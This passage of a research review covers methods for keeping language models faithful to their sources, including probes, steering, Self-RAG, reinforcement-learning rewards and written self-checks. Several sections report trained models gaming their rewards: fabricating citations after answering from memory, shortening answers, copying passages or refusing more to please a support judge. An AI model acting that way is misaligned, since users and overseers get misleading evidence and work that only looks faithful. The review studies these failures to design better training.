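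In a separate experiment on US states and countries, a direction learned on one subject identified high-authority prompts on the other almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.995. The wording changed how often the model followed the claim by 45 to 49 percentage points, but swapping values along the direction learned on the other subject had almost no effect at any single layer. Identifying a signal accurately is therefore not enough to show that the model uses it. The model may still use the signal, since single-layer swaps were also weaker in the colour task and this experiment didn't try the repeated version.

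A medical study found a similar gap. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B to identify urgent cases among 400 patient descriptions and messages. The model identified only 65 of the 144 urgent cases, although a probe on its hidden states separated urgent from other cases with an AUC of 0.98. Adding a vector to the hidden states at the highest strength tested corrected 19 of the 79 missed cases but made the model miss 4 of the 65 it had identified. At a tenth of that strength, the vector corrected 5 cases and made the model miss 5 others, while a random vector corrected 7.

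However, the probe's score may overstate what the model registers. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 urgent cases, while 188 of the 256 other cases were real messages. A probe that could only distinguish physician-written cases from real messages would reach an AUC of about 0.83.

Basu and colleagues tried a second model, Steerling-8B, which passes its computation through named medical concepts. Suppressing concepts related to the hazard corrected 17 of 85 missed cases, but suppressing random concepts corrected 26, so the 17 corrections are not evidence that targeting hazard-related concepts helped.

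### Controls for a test of source support

To find out whether a probe reads support, researchers could keep the claim the same and change the source. Take the claim "Revenue in 2022 was 3100 million":

| Source | Correct verdict |
|---|---|
| Gives 3100 million for 2022 | Supported |
| Gives the same fact in other words | Supported |
| Gives 2900 million for 2022 | Unsupported |
| Gives 3100 million, but for 2021 | Unsupported |

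The claim has the same wording and truth value in every row, so a probe that detects only false claims or unfamiliar entities should fail. The paraphrase tests whether the probe depends on matching words, and the last row tests whether it detects the link between the figure and the year.

An intervention needs further controls. Random vectors of the same length show whether any disturbance would have the same effect. Directions built from randomly reassigned labels show whether the effect depends on the training examples being labeled correctly. Shih and colleagues found that adding a second direction roughly doubled the effect of their swaps, but directions built from shuffled labels did at least as well in all 99 trials. Deliberately wrong sources show whether the edit makes the model follow the source or only helps it give true answers. Sources that omit the answer show whether the edit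 makes the model more likely to invent one.

Huang also recommends counting repairs and harm separately. In the triage experiment, the strongest vector repaired 24 per cent of the missed cases and harmed 6 per cent of the correct ones. The same net gain could come from far more repairs and far more harm.

Finally, an edit can damage abilities unrelated to the target. Huang cites an experiment on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model in which editing selected heads raised the share of answers that were both true and informative from 30.5 to 42.3 per cent. The edit also made the model worse at predicting ordinary web text, raising its average loss per token from 2.16 to 2.41.

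## Training experiments: rewarding and teaching source checking

Steering changes the hidden states of an already trained model. Researchers can instead train the model to stay closer to its source without a second run or a separate checker at every token.

Training a model to check sources can make it less likely to write unsupported sentences, or it can teach the model to compare what it has written with the source and act on any mismatch. Either would raise a faithfulness score, so telling them apart requires a test in which the output already contains a statement the source doesn't support.

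In one such test, researchers give the model the revenue source and an opening with a deliberate error, "Revenue fell to 2400 million in 2022", and let it continue. The 2400 figure belongs to 2021, so a model that checks the source should correct it, while one that has only learned to write supported sentences may go on to explain the fall.

Another test changes the source midway. After the model has written "Revenue in 2022 was 3100 million", researchers change 3100 to 2900 in the source and let the model continue. If the next sentence gives growth of 500 million, which follows from 2900, the model is still drawing on the source. If it gives 700 million, which follows from 3100, the model is relying on its own earlier sentence. Following the new source shows only that the model uses it. Going back to correct the 3100 would show that the model checks what it has written against the source.

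### Grades written into the text

Self-RAG, which Asai and colleagues introduced in 2023, was an early attempt to teach a model to check its output against a source. They added special tokens to the model's vocabulary, which it generates to indicate whether to search and to grade its own work. Before writing a sentence, the model grades whether a retrieved passage is relevant. After writing it, the model grades whether the passage supports the sentence fully, partly or not at all. At the end, it rates how useful the answer is.

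To teach a model to produce these grades, Asai and colleagues had GPT-4 grade a sample of texts and trained a smaller critic model to reproduce its grades. The critic then inserted grades into about 150,000 training examples. They trained the final model on these examples with ordinary next-token prediction, so it generates both the text and the grades without the critic.

The grades also steer decoding. The model drafts the next sentence once for each retrieved passage, and the program reads off how probable each grade is:

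$$\text{support} = \frac{p_{\text{full}} + 0.5\,p_{\text{part}}}{p_{\text{full}} + p_{\text{part}} + p_{\text{none}}}$$

A draft with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 gets a support score of 0.8, while one with 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 gets 0.35. The program adds the weighted grades to the sentence's probability and keeps the best drafts. An operator can make the system stricter without retraining it by increasing the weight on support.

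Self-RAG avoids the problem of unfinished claims because it grades whole sentences. But the same network writes and grades them, and the program can only choose among the drafts it has. Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) later retrained Self-RAG on a newer 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, and compared it with other systems on medical questions in *MedAgent-R1*. They counted a claim as fabricated if it had no citation or if the cited passage didn't support it. Self-RAG fabricated 12.5 per cent of its claims, compared with 17.7 per cent for the same model with standard retrieval. A system that only refined its search queries fabricated 13.8 per cent, so the grading may account for little of the improvement.

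### Rewarding answers, then rewarding support

Most recent work uses reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to one question, a program scores them, and training makes the tokens of above-average answers more likely. In the most common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), every token of answer $i$ gets the weight

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $R_i$ is the answer's reward, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If two of eight answers earn 1 and the others 0, the tokens of the two get a weight of +1.73 and the rest −0.58. The reward can come from a slow checker, since the finished model runs without it.

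Chen and colleagues used this method to compare a reward for correct answers with one that also required support from sources. Their medical agent searches guidelines, drug databases and research abstracts, writes a summary of the evidence with numbered citations, and then answers an exam question. The researchers first trained it on about 38,000 filtered examples from stronger models. The last column of the table below gives accuracy after they replaced everything the agent had retrieved with results for unrelated questions.

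| Training | Accuracy, per cent | Fabricated claims, per cent | Accuracy with unrelated sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 69.6 | 16.5 | 61.3 |
| Plus a reward for correct answers | 74.6 | 31.8 | 69.4 |
| Plus a reward that requires support | 75.1 | 4.7 | 58.5 |

Rewarding only correct answers improved the agent's accuracy by 5 points but nearly doubled its rate of fabrication. The agent had learned to answer from memory and add citations afterwards. In one illustration, it recommends the right heart drug but cites a trial as showing 38 per cent fewer events, when the retrieved trial showed 14 per cent fewer.

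The remedy is a gate on the accuracy reward. A language-inference model, which estimates whether one text follows from another, scores each claim against the passages it cites. If every claim scores above 0.7, the support reward $r_s$ is their average; otherwise it is −0.5. The total is

$$R = r_{\text{acc}} \cdot \mathbf{1}[r_s > 0] + 0.5\,r_s + 0.2\,r_{\text{search}} - 0.1\,r_{\text{calls}}$$

Here $r_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 for a correct answer, $r_{\text{search}}$ is the share of searches that returned something relevant, and $r_{\text{calls}}$ is the share of the search budget the agent used. If an agent makes two of a possible eight searches and both return something relevant, a correct answer whose claims average 0.9 earns 1 + 0.45 + 0.2 − 0.025 = 1.625. If one claim is fabricated, the same answer earns −0.25 + 0.2 − 0.025 = −0.075. A wrong answer with supported claims earns 0.625, which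 is more than a correct answer with a fabricated claim earns.

Removing only the gate raised fabrication from 4.7 to 12.8 per cent, with almost no change in accuracy. GPT-5.5 judged the claims, and two physicians who reviewed 300 of them agreed with it in 91 per cent of cases. Some of the improvement may come from better citing habits, because a true claim without a citation counts as fabricated.

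The last column of the table shows the results of a version of the source swap. Unrelated sources lowered the gated agent's accuracy by 17 points but the answer-rewarded agent's by only 5, so the gate made the agent depend more on what it retrieved. This isn't evidence that the agent checked its claims against the sources, because the swap happened before it wrote its summary and the new passages were irrelevant rather than contradictory. An agent that compared its claims with such passages would ideally have said that they didn't help. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their reward enforces support by the cited text but doesn't ensure that the evidence influenced the decision.

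Other agents trained on outcomes show a similar weakness. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) scored how well the reasoning of three search agents followed the text they had retrieved. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the best agent scored 0.586 and another, Search-R1, scored 0.564. But without scores from before training, these figures can't show that the reward caused this weakness.

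### Rewarding each step of the reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before the answer, and unsupported claims are more common in the reasoning than in the answer. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examined a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on questions about news articles. The article supported 67 per cent of the model's final answers, but only 6 per cent of its reasoning texts had no unsupported sentences. That share rises to 39 per cent if only the steps that mattered to the answer are counted.

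These errors can matter even when the answer is right. The researchers had GPT-5.2 write new questions based on unsupported steps that had preceded correct answers, and the model got 59 per cent of them wrong. That rate is inflated because they kept the hardest of five candidate questions each time.

Their training method, FaithRL, gives credit to individual sentences in two ways. If the final answer is correct, a small checker scores each reasoning sentence +1 or −1 for support. FaithRL also cuts the reasoning off just before the first unsupported sentence and has the model continue again from there. Training uses both versions. If the original earns a reward of $R$ and the new one $R'$, the shared opening receives their average, and the two endings differ from it by

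$$\pm\,\frac{R' - R}{2}$$

When $R = 0$ and $R' = 1$, the opening gets 0.5, the new ending gets a further +0.5 and the old ending gets −0.5. Training therefore compares the two endings directly at the point where the model went wrong.

Over five question sets, the results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model were as follows. Accuracy here is the overlap in words with the reference answer.

| Training | Answers supported, per cent | Accuracy, per cent |
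|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2 | 44.9 |
| GRPO | 77.3 | 38.7 |
| FaithRL | 79.8 | 62.3 |

Nie and colleagues also report that rewarding only the outcome made the reasoning less faithful, which agrees with the medical experiment. However, the table shows that GRPO made the final answers more faithful. The harm appeared in the reasoning, whereas in the medical agent it appeared in the evidence summary that clinicians would read.

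Supervising the reasoning helped in some experiments but not others. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared rewards that covered all the reasoning, a summary of it, or only the final answer. Covering all the reasoning improved results on FACTS Grounding, a test of long answers based on a supplied document, but worsened them on LongFact, which supplies no document. When the reward covered the summary, 79.4 per cent of answers from each of two models were fully supported on FACTS Grounding, compared with 82.3 and 82.4 per cent without supervision of the reasoning.

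Wang and colleagues suspect that their judge treated tentative steps as final claims. If so, step-level rewards may discourage models from checking their own work. Suppose a model writes, "Revenue in 2022 was 2400 million. No, that was 2021." The second sentence is a useful check, but a sentence-by-sentence reward penalises the first and may teach the model to avoid writing either. FaithRL's second attempts also start from an error-free prefix, so the model practises avoiding mistakes without learning to recover from them.

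Consistent reasoning also doesn't prove that a model checked its source. In *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (2026), a judge rewards reasoning that follows its plan, fits its citations, is supported by the documents and leads to the answer. The paper describes this consistency as a property of the written text, not as a claim about the computation that produced the answer.

### Long documents

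All these rewards depend on a judge, and judges become less reliable as the source gets longer. Reflection AI's *BEAM MODEL TECHNICAL REPORT* (2026) gives this as the reason for training Beam on long documents in two ways. Beam is an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them for each token.

In the first set of tasks, judges grade the model's responses. A program puts between 2 and 40 documents on one topic into the input, and the model answers a question that requires combining them. One judge decides whether the response addresses every part of the request, and another decides whether the documents support every claim.

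The second set replaces the judges with a database. In outline, a program

1. runs a query on a table, which yields an exact answer and the rows it came from,
2. turns those rows into documents and mixes in distracting ones, and
3. asks the model the question in words and compares its answer with the query's.

Suppose a table lists revenue and costs by year. A query could find the year with the highest revenue and then look up the costs for that year. The model would have to find and compare all the revenue figures, then use the result for a second search. Longer queries produce harder questions, and the reward remains exact however long the documents are.

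But this second reward depends only on the answer, as did the one that increased fabrication in the medical agent. That agent gained reward by answering from memory, and tables of invented facts would remove much of that advantage. The reward still wouldn't penalise an unsupported sentence in the explanation. After training that included both sets of tasks, Beam answered 67 per cent of the questions in LongBench-v2, a test of understanding long inputs, compared with 50.1 per cent for human experts. This is a strong result for reading long documents, but the test scores answers rather than the support for each claim. Reflection AI also trained Beam on much else, so the score does not show how much these tasks contributed.

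### Pleasing the judge by saying less

A model rewarded for avoiding unsupported claims can raise its reward by making fewer claims. In Wang and colleagues' 2025 experiments, an answer received the main reward only if the source supported every claim. For MiMo, a 7-billion-parameter model, the share of fully supported answers on FACTS Grounding rose from 35.0 to 82.3 per cent, while the number of claims per answer fell from 14.2 to 6.2.

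The share of claims that were supported did rise, from 85.2 to 95.4 per cent. But shortening the answers can by itself raise the headline figure substantially. If errors were independent and each claim kept its original 85.2 per cent chance of being supported, an answer with 14.2 claims would be entirely correct about 10 per cent of the time (0.852 to the power of 14.2), and one with 6.2 claims about 37 per cent. The shorter answers also contained less than half as many supported claims, about 5.9 each instead of 12.1.

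This happened although the reward already included a penalty for answers with little information. Wang and colleagues tried two other rewards. One favored answers that a judge found more informative than the original model's, but it didn't increase the number of claims. The other rewarded the number of claims directly, which increased it but gave the lowest accuracy of the methods they compared.

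Training can make a model's refusals depend on a particular instruction. In the same paper, half the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When the researchers left that instruction out at test time, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero, because it had learned to refuse only when told to.

A second loophole is copying. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to maximise the share of sentences that the retrieved passages supported. That share rose from 87 to 99 per cent, but answers shrank from 74 words to 14 and the proportion of copied text rose from 39 to 73 per cent. The share of expected short answers that appeared in the model's output fell from 45.5 to 27.6 per cent.

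The reward makes this predictable. If the passages support a share $s_a$ of the model's own sentences and $s_c$ of the copied ones, and $\rho$ is the share of sentences it copies, then

$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

With $s_a = 0.85$ and $s_c = 0.95$, increasing copying from 40 to 70 per cent raises the reward from 0.89 to 0.92, although the model's own sentences are no more reliable. Someone who wants quotations may not mind, but when a question calls for explanation or synthesis, the model has raised its score by copying instead of doing what was asked.

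With a penalty on copying, the model exploited other loopholes instead, declining 64.5 per cent of questions and writing many empty sentences, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. A penalty for moving too far from the original model limited copying, but refusals rose from 6 to 15 per cent.

Pham and colleagues therefore give credit to a sentence only if the model didn't copy it, the passages support it, and the question alone doesn't. Training compares each sentence with all the others written for that question, so an empty sentence gains nothing from appearing in a good answer. Across four models and five question sets, the error rate of the model's own sentences fell by a median of 38 per cent, and the number of supported ones rose by 46 per cent. Human annotators found a smaller improvement in one setting, where the share of unsupported sentences fell from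 33.2 to 24.8 per cent. But the method gives no credit for declining to answer, so the models refused less often even when the passages didn't contain the answer.

Another approach specifies what a good answer should contain. In Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, largely the same team as in 2025 had language models write a rubric for each question, listing required and optional points. Required points make up 80 per cent of the coverage score $C$, and optional ones count only once the answer includes all the required ones. The reward is

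$$R = 0.5\,G + 0.4\,C + 0.1\,P$$

where $G$ is 1 if the answer has no unsupported sentence, and $P$ is 1 if a judge prefers it to the original model's answer.

In the revenue example, the rubric might require the 2022 figure and the direction of change, with the growth rate as an optional point. An answer that gives only the figure has a coverage of 0.4, and a complete answer has a coverage of 1. Leaving $P$ aside, the short answer scores 0.5 + 0.16 = 0.66 and the complete one scores 0.9. A reward for support alone would give both answers 1, so it would not encourage the model to add the missing points. Under the rubric reward, a complete answer with one invented cause would score 0.4.

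Wang and colleagues tested the rewards on several collections, some of which had no sources. The most relevant results here are those for Qwen3-4B on FACTS Grounding, averaged over two judges.

| Reward | Fully supported answers, per cent | Rubric coverage, per cent | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 44 | 60 | 9.5 |
| Support only | 81 | 43 | 4.6 |
| Rubric only | 25 | 85 | 28.4 |
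| Support, rubric and preference | 58 | 75 | 15.4 |

The combined reward improved both measures over the original model, but the gain in fully supported answers was less than half of that from rewarding support alone. This measure puts longer answers at a disadvantage, because a single unsupported sentence disqualifies an answer whether it has five sentences or fifteen. Over all four collections, rewarding support alone raised the rate of full support from 21 to 41 per cent and cut coverage from 46 to 33.

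An 8-billion-parameter Llama model did better on FACTS Grounding. When trained with the combined reward, it gave fully supported answers about 76 per cent of the time, matching the support-only version, and its coverage was 70 per cent, compared with 42 per cent for support-only. The model's published overall averages don't agree with the separate results, so these findings need confirmation. Support-only training also made both models worse at creative writing, where there is no source to check.

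Saying less is therefore a problem, but it can be avoided. In the medical experiment, the gated agent's evidence summaries also matched physicians' lists of key claims better than before, with an F1 of 82.6 compared with 65.1. These rewards are all lower when the model leaves information out. They still train the model to write supported text without requiring it to check that text against the source.

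### Training the check itself

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, trained a model to act on warnings about its own claims. They used Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, and probes that read its hidden states. The procedure runs in four steps:

1. One probe finds each factual claim as the model writes, and another estimates whether it is false.
2. If the estimate passes a threshold, the program asks the model in a separate context whether to keep, retract or correct the claim.
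3. Further probes grade the retraction or correction, which provides the reward during training.
4. When the system is in use, the program can insert the best of several attempts into the answer before the model continues.

The probes were trained on verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search, and cost about a ninetieth as much to run. During training, the reward probes read the hidden states of a frozen copy of the original model, which makes it harder for the model to learn to exploit them. The reward probes also chose better corrections than Gemma did when asked to grade its own attempts in writing, with a success rate nearly 15 percentage points higher at 256 attempts per error.

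The complete system cut false claims by 58 per cent. Of this, 10 points came from the trained model writing fewer false claims in the first place, 13 from the corrections and retractions themselves, and 35 from their effect on the rest of the answer. The largest part therefore came from changing the prefix, which is consistent with the case for early checking. Removing an error may have prevented others, or the visible corrections may have made the model more cautious.

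Training accounted for only part of the improvement. The untrained model, with the same probes and inserted corrections, showed a reduction of about 31 per cent. Shorter answers explain little of the rest, since the trained model made 63.4 claims per answer without inserted corrections, compared with 63.6 before training. With corrections inserted, it made 59.1.

In this system the probes detect false claims, and the model learns how to respond to them. Detection is the weaker step, since the probes missed 44 per cent of the false claims, while the model failed to deal properly with 42 per cent of those they caught. Like the entity probes described earlier, these probes test claims against the web rather than a supplied source. Prasad and colleagues would need new labels based on the source to train the probes to detect whether it supports a claim.

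A model can also learn to detect errors itself. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained three Qwen2.5 models only to judge whether their own solutions to mathematics problems were correct. Each training batch contained equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so a model couldn't succeed by always giving the same verdict. For comparison, they trained the same models in the usual way, by rewarding them for solving the problems. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The judging test used another model's solutions.

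| Model | Solving, trained to solve | Solving, trained to judge | Judging, untrained | Judging, trained to solve | Judging, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2 | 21.7 | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| 3B | 28.5 | 29.5 | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| 7B | 38.9 | 38.4 | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

Models that had only practised judging solved about as many problems as those that had practised solving. They also wrote less, with the 7-billion-parameter model using about a quarter as many tokens. Learning to solve problems did little or nothing to make the two smaller models better judges. This asymmetry nearly disappeared in the largest model, and it may not hold at larger sizes.

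Chen and colleagues also ran the planted-error test. GPT-4.1 inserted mistakes into the opening steps of solutions to 1,545 problems, and the models continued from there. The model trained to judge recovered much more often than the untrained one, while the model trained to solve improved only slightly. Among these experiments, this is the best evidence that training can teach a model to catch errors in text it has already written.

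It is unknown whether that carries over to checking against sources, and Chen and colleagues leave other domains as an open question. Source checking should be easier in one respect. To catch "2400" in a sentence about 2022, a model only has to find the right figure in its input, whereas checking a mathematics problem may require a new derivation. But a program can mark the final answer to a mathematics problem as right or wrong, while deciding whether a source supports each of the many claims in a summary takes judgement.

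A direct test would train a model only to judge its own summaries against their sources. Researchers would then measure whether it wrote better summaries and whether it corrected a planted error, "2400". Getting reliable labels would be the main difficulty, because human annotators missed many errors in RAGTruth, and a model trained on an automatic checker's verdicts could learn the checker's mistakes.

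## Experiments with written checks: before, between and after sentences

A model can also check its output in writing, without special training or access to its internal activations. It can copy the relevant passages before it writes, stop after each section to check its claims, or review the finished draft. These checks apply to complete claims, but the same model often writes both the claim and the check.

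### Choosing passages before writing

Huang describes methods that select short spans of the source before each sentence and group the spans that together justify it. For the growth rate, a model would select both revenue figures and then write "Revenue grew by 29.2 per cent", so a reader could trace the calculation. But a span can leave out necessary context. If the model selects "3100 million in 2022" without "Revenue was", it has to infer what the figure measures.

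Hsu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CaLM*, included among their comparisons a simpler version of this idea, in which a model first extracted snippets from each retrieved document and then wrote a cited answer from them. They tested GPT-3.5 and Google's text-unicorn with different search systems. On QAMPARI, which asks for lists of names, the snippets raised citation precision (roughly, the share of citations that help to support their statement) by 0.3 to 3.7 points. On two question sets that needed answers in prose, the snippets lowered it in all six comparisons, by 1.0 to 11.1 points.

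The comparison isn't exact, because the snippets came from nine documents and the ordinary version used five. The pattern still makes sense, because extraction usually preserves a name but may omit the conditions and context that an explanation depends on. Hsu and colleagues also suggest that mistakes in extraction carry over into the answer, especially when the search returns many irrelevant documents.

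### Checking each section before the next

The next opportunity for a check is a pause between sections. Singh (2026), in *RH-RAG*, describes a system for writing long reports from confidential documents with models small enough to run locally. It plans an outline, writes one section at a time and checks each section as follows:

1. A language model splits the section into separate factual claims.
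2. For each claim, the program retrieves five passages, and a small language-inference (or entailment) model labels the claim supported, unsupported or contradicted.
3. If at least 80 per cent of the claims are supported, the program accepts the section.
4. Otherwise it turns the failed claims into new search queries, and a language model revises the sentences that failed. This can happen up to three times.

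After accepting a section, the program updates a short running summary, which the model reads before writing the next section. Checking each section before accepting it therefore keeps some errors out of the text that later sections build on. But the threshold is 80 per cent, so a section about the example company that makes five claims passes if four are supported, even if the fifth is the unsupported claim that exports caused the growth.

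The table compares the system with and without this loop, using a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The first results column shows a simpler system that also searches at two levels of detail but writes the whole text in one pass. SummaC and AlignScore are automatic measures of consistency with the source.

| Documents | Measure | One pass | RH-RAG without checks | RH-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literary | SummaC | 46.3 | 41.7 | 47.6 |
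| | AlignScore | 71.3 | 73.3 | 76.7 |
| Financial | SummaC | 43.2 | 42.8 | 48.7 |
| | AlignScore | 73.1 | 74.2 | 78.5 |
| Legal | SummaC | 44.7 | 41.4 | 47.5 |
| | AlignScore | 72.6 | 73.7 | 78.3 |

The checks account for most of the improvement. Without them, planning and writing in sections scored worse than a single pass on SummaC and only slightly better on AlignScore. But SummaC, like the checks, relies on entailment, so revising text until it passes an entailment model should raise the SummaC score even if both models miss the same errors. The AlignScore gains are somewhat better evidence, but AlignScore is also automatic, and Singh reports no human check of the claims.

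Raising the threshold to 90 per cent improved both scores a little further and led to more revision. In legal documents, the entailment model began rejecting valid claims because their wording didn't appear in the retrieved passages. The extra revisions sometimes made the text less fluent without making it more accurate.

### Reviewing a draft from memory

The best-known written checks date from 2023 and come after the draft. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), a model writes a draft, writes feedback on it, and then revises it using that feedback. It repeats this up to four times, with the earlier drafts and feedback still in its input.

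This worked well for style. People or automatic judges preferred GPT-4's revised dialogue replies 75 per cent of the time and the originals 25 per cent. On mathematics problems, however, GPT-4's accuracy rose only from 92.9 to 93.1 per cent. The difficulty was finding the errors, as ChatGPT's feedback on 94 per cent of the problems was that everything looked good. Accuracy rose by over 5 points when an outside source told the model that its answer was wrong. None of the seven tasks tested whether a document supported the output.

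Chain-of-Verification, by Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, replaces general feedback with specific questions:

1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It writes questions that would test the facts in the draft.
3. It answers those questions.
4. It rewrites the draft in light of the answers.

In one example, ChatGPT listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York. When asked separately where she was born, it correctly answered Chicago. Llama 65B, the main model in the experiments, also did better on separate questions. It answered about 70 per cent of them correctly, while only about 17 per cent of the names in its lists were right.

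The third step works better if the model can't see its draft, because otherwise it tends to repeat the draft's mistakes. On short biographies, an automatic checker confirmed 55.9 per cent of the facts in the first drafts. This share rose to 60.8 per cent when the model wrote the questions and answers with the draft in view, and to 63.7 per cent when it answered each question in a separate prompt. It rose to 71.4 per cent when the model also explicitly compared each answer with the draft.

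That last version also cut the number of facts per biography from 16.6 to 12.3. Multiplying the averages suggests that most of the removed facts were unconfirmed, since unconfirmed facts fell from about 7.3 to 3.5 and confirmed ones only from about 9.3 to 8.8.

Open questions also gave better results than yes-or-no questions, which models tended to answer "yes" whether or not the fact was true. For a summary of the revenue source, this suggests asking "What was revenue in 2022?" instead of "Was revenue 2400 million in 2022?"

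But Dhuliawala and colleagues tested the method only on what the model remembered, without giving it a source. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that a model that checks itself without outside information may confirm a wrong answer.

A third experiment, in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), showed how harmful such a review could be. Models answered a question, reviewed their answer and answered again. The table gives their accuracy in per cent before the review and after two rounds.

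| Model | School mathematics | Common sense | Facts from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9 → 74.7 | 75.8 → 41.8 | 26.0 → 25.0 |
| GPT-4 | 95.5 → 89.0 | 82.0 → 80.0 | 49.0 → 43.0 |

The test of facts had only 100 questions, so the differences in its scores are uncertain, but no score in the table improved. In mathematics, GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. Earlier studies had reported gains from self-correction because they used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. With that help, GPT-4's score in mathematics rose to 97.5 per cent.

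These models are several generations old, and later training has made checking a routine part of how models reason, so the experiment is poor evidence about current models. It does explain why a review is likely to fail when the model can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, because asking it to reconsider can lead it to change both.

### Recognising a fact and producing it

Self-checking can work only if a model judges answers better than it produces them. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) studied this generation–verification gap for facts a model has memorised. Eight open models were trained on invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease. The models learned to recognise a correct statement before they could produce the answer. After further training on unrelated facts, they lost the ability to produce the answer before the ability to recognise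 it.

The same gap appeared in commercial models. Asked for the scores of professional basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right half the time. When it judged proposed scores, it accepted 80 per cent of the correct ones and rejected 88 per cent of the wrong ones. (Guessing gets half of such yes-or-no judgements right but almost no scores, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.)

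If the model judged its own answers equally well, out of 100 answers it would keep 40 right ones and 6 wrong ones and discard the other 54. But its own mistakes are probably harder to reject, because they are the wrong scores it found most plausible. In a related test that supports this, models had to say whether a song had held a particular position in the US music charts in a given week. They were better at rejecting a random song from the top ten than one that had held that position a week earlier or later. Accepting a song from the wrong week resembles the mistake of giving the 2021 revenue for 2022.

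Another finding suggests that models shouldn't check a document's contents from memory. When Davidson and colleagues trained the models on a changed answer to a question, the models began giving the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct. If a company restated its 2022 revenue from 2900 to 3100 million, a model that had learned both figures might approve either, although the document supports only one.

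More reasoning barely changed how often models gave the right answer or how well they judged proposed answers overall, but it made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both right and wrong statements.

### Rechecking while reasoning

Reasoning models check their own work without a special prompt. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 classify the steps that four such models wrote while solving mathematics problems. About a third of the steps were reflections on the model's own work. In one of the models, Qwen3-8B, 40 to 58 per cent of those reflections rechecked an earlier result, and 85 to 95 per cent of the rechecks confirmed it.

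A perfect checker would confirm 85 per cent of the claims in a summary where 85 per cent are supported, so frequent confirmation doesn't mean the checks are wasted. A checker's usefulness depends on whether the remaining checks catch the errors.

Some rechecks evidently help. When the researchers interrupted every recheck by inserting an instruction to move on, the solutions became 11 to 13 per cent shorter, but average accuracy fell by 1.4 to 2.5 points. They then tried to interrupt only the useless rechecks. Each time a recheck began, a program looked up 30 similar rechecks from earlier problems and interrupted the new one if more than 80 per cent of the earlier ones had changed nothing. This shortened the solutions by 8 to 9 per cent. Average accuracy rose by about half a point in two models and fell by 0.9 points in the third.

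A similar policy might suit summaries, where a system could always recheck dates and figures but not the kinds of statements it rarely gets wrong. But these results come from mathematics, and the generation–verification study concerns memory, so neither measures whether longer reasoning makes a summary more faithful to its document.

### Checking with the source in view

Self-review probably works better with a source, because a model reviewing a summary can reread the document, while a model reviewing a remembered fact relies on the same memory that produced it. In Zhang and colleagues' flight experiment, for example, GPT-4 often rejected its own invented flights when asked about them separately.

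Revision doesn't always help, even when the model has the information it needs to check its draft. One task in Self-Refine was to write text containing 20 to 30 given words. The words stayed in the input, so the model could compare its draft with them, as it could with a source. Revision raised the share of words included from 44 to 67 per cent. Huang and colleagues then put the requirements from the feedback prompt into the first instruction. The first draft now included 81.8 per cent of the words, and revision lowered that to 75.1 per cent, so much of the apparent benefit had come from clearer instructions. In tests of source checking, the instructions for the first draft should therefore already tell the model to use only the source.

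The main method in CaLM, which offers more encouraging evidence, uses two models. One writes an answer with citations, and the other answers the same question from the cited passages alone. If the two answers share enough wording, the program accepts the first. Otherwise, it keeps the statements on which the answers agree, adds new documents and has the first model try again, up to a total of four attempts.

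In the revenue example, suppose the model writes that revenue in 2022 was 2900 million and cites the source sentence. The second model is given only that sentence, not the first answer, so it can't simply repeat that answer. It should answer 3100 million, and the mismatch reveals the error.

The results below are for text-unicorn on QAMPARI.

| Second model | Passages it read | Citation precision, per cent |
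|---|---|---|
| None | None | 25.5 |
| text-unicorn itself | Only those cited | 28.0 |
| A smaller model (13 billion parameters) | Only those cited | 28.5 |
| The same smaller model | All those given to the first model | 25.2 |

The model did nearly as well checking itself as with a separate checker. With GPT-3.5, self-checking helped less, raising precision from 21.8 to 22.9 per cent, compared with 25.2 for the smaller model.

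The loop also brings in new documents, which alone could improve the answers. The last row of the table suggests that the added documents don't explain the better citations, because the loop still added them there but precision was no higher than without any check. The improvement depended on limiting the second model to the cited passages. Hsu and colleagues tested this only with the smaller model. Comparing answers by shared wording is also crude, since "3100 million in 2021" and "3100 million in 2022" share most of their words.

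So the failures of 2023 don't necessarily mean that checks against a source will fail. A review is more likely to succeed if the model rereads the evidence, answers a specific question and doesn't see the draft until it has an answer.

### Repairing what the check finds

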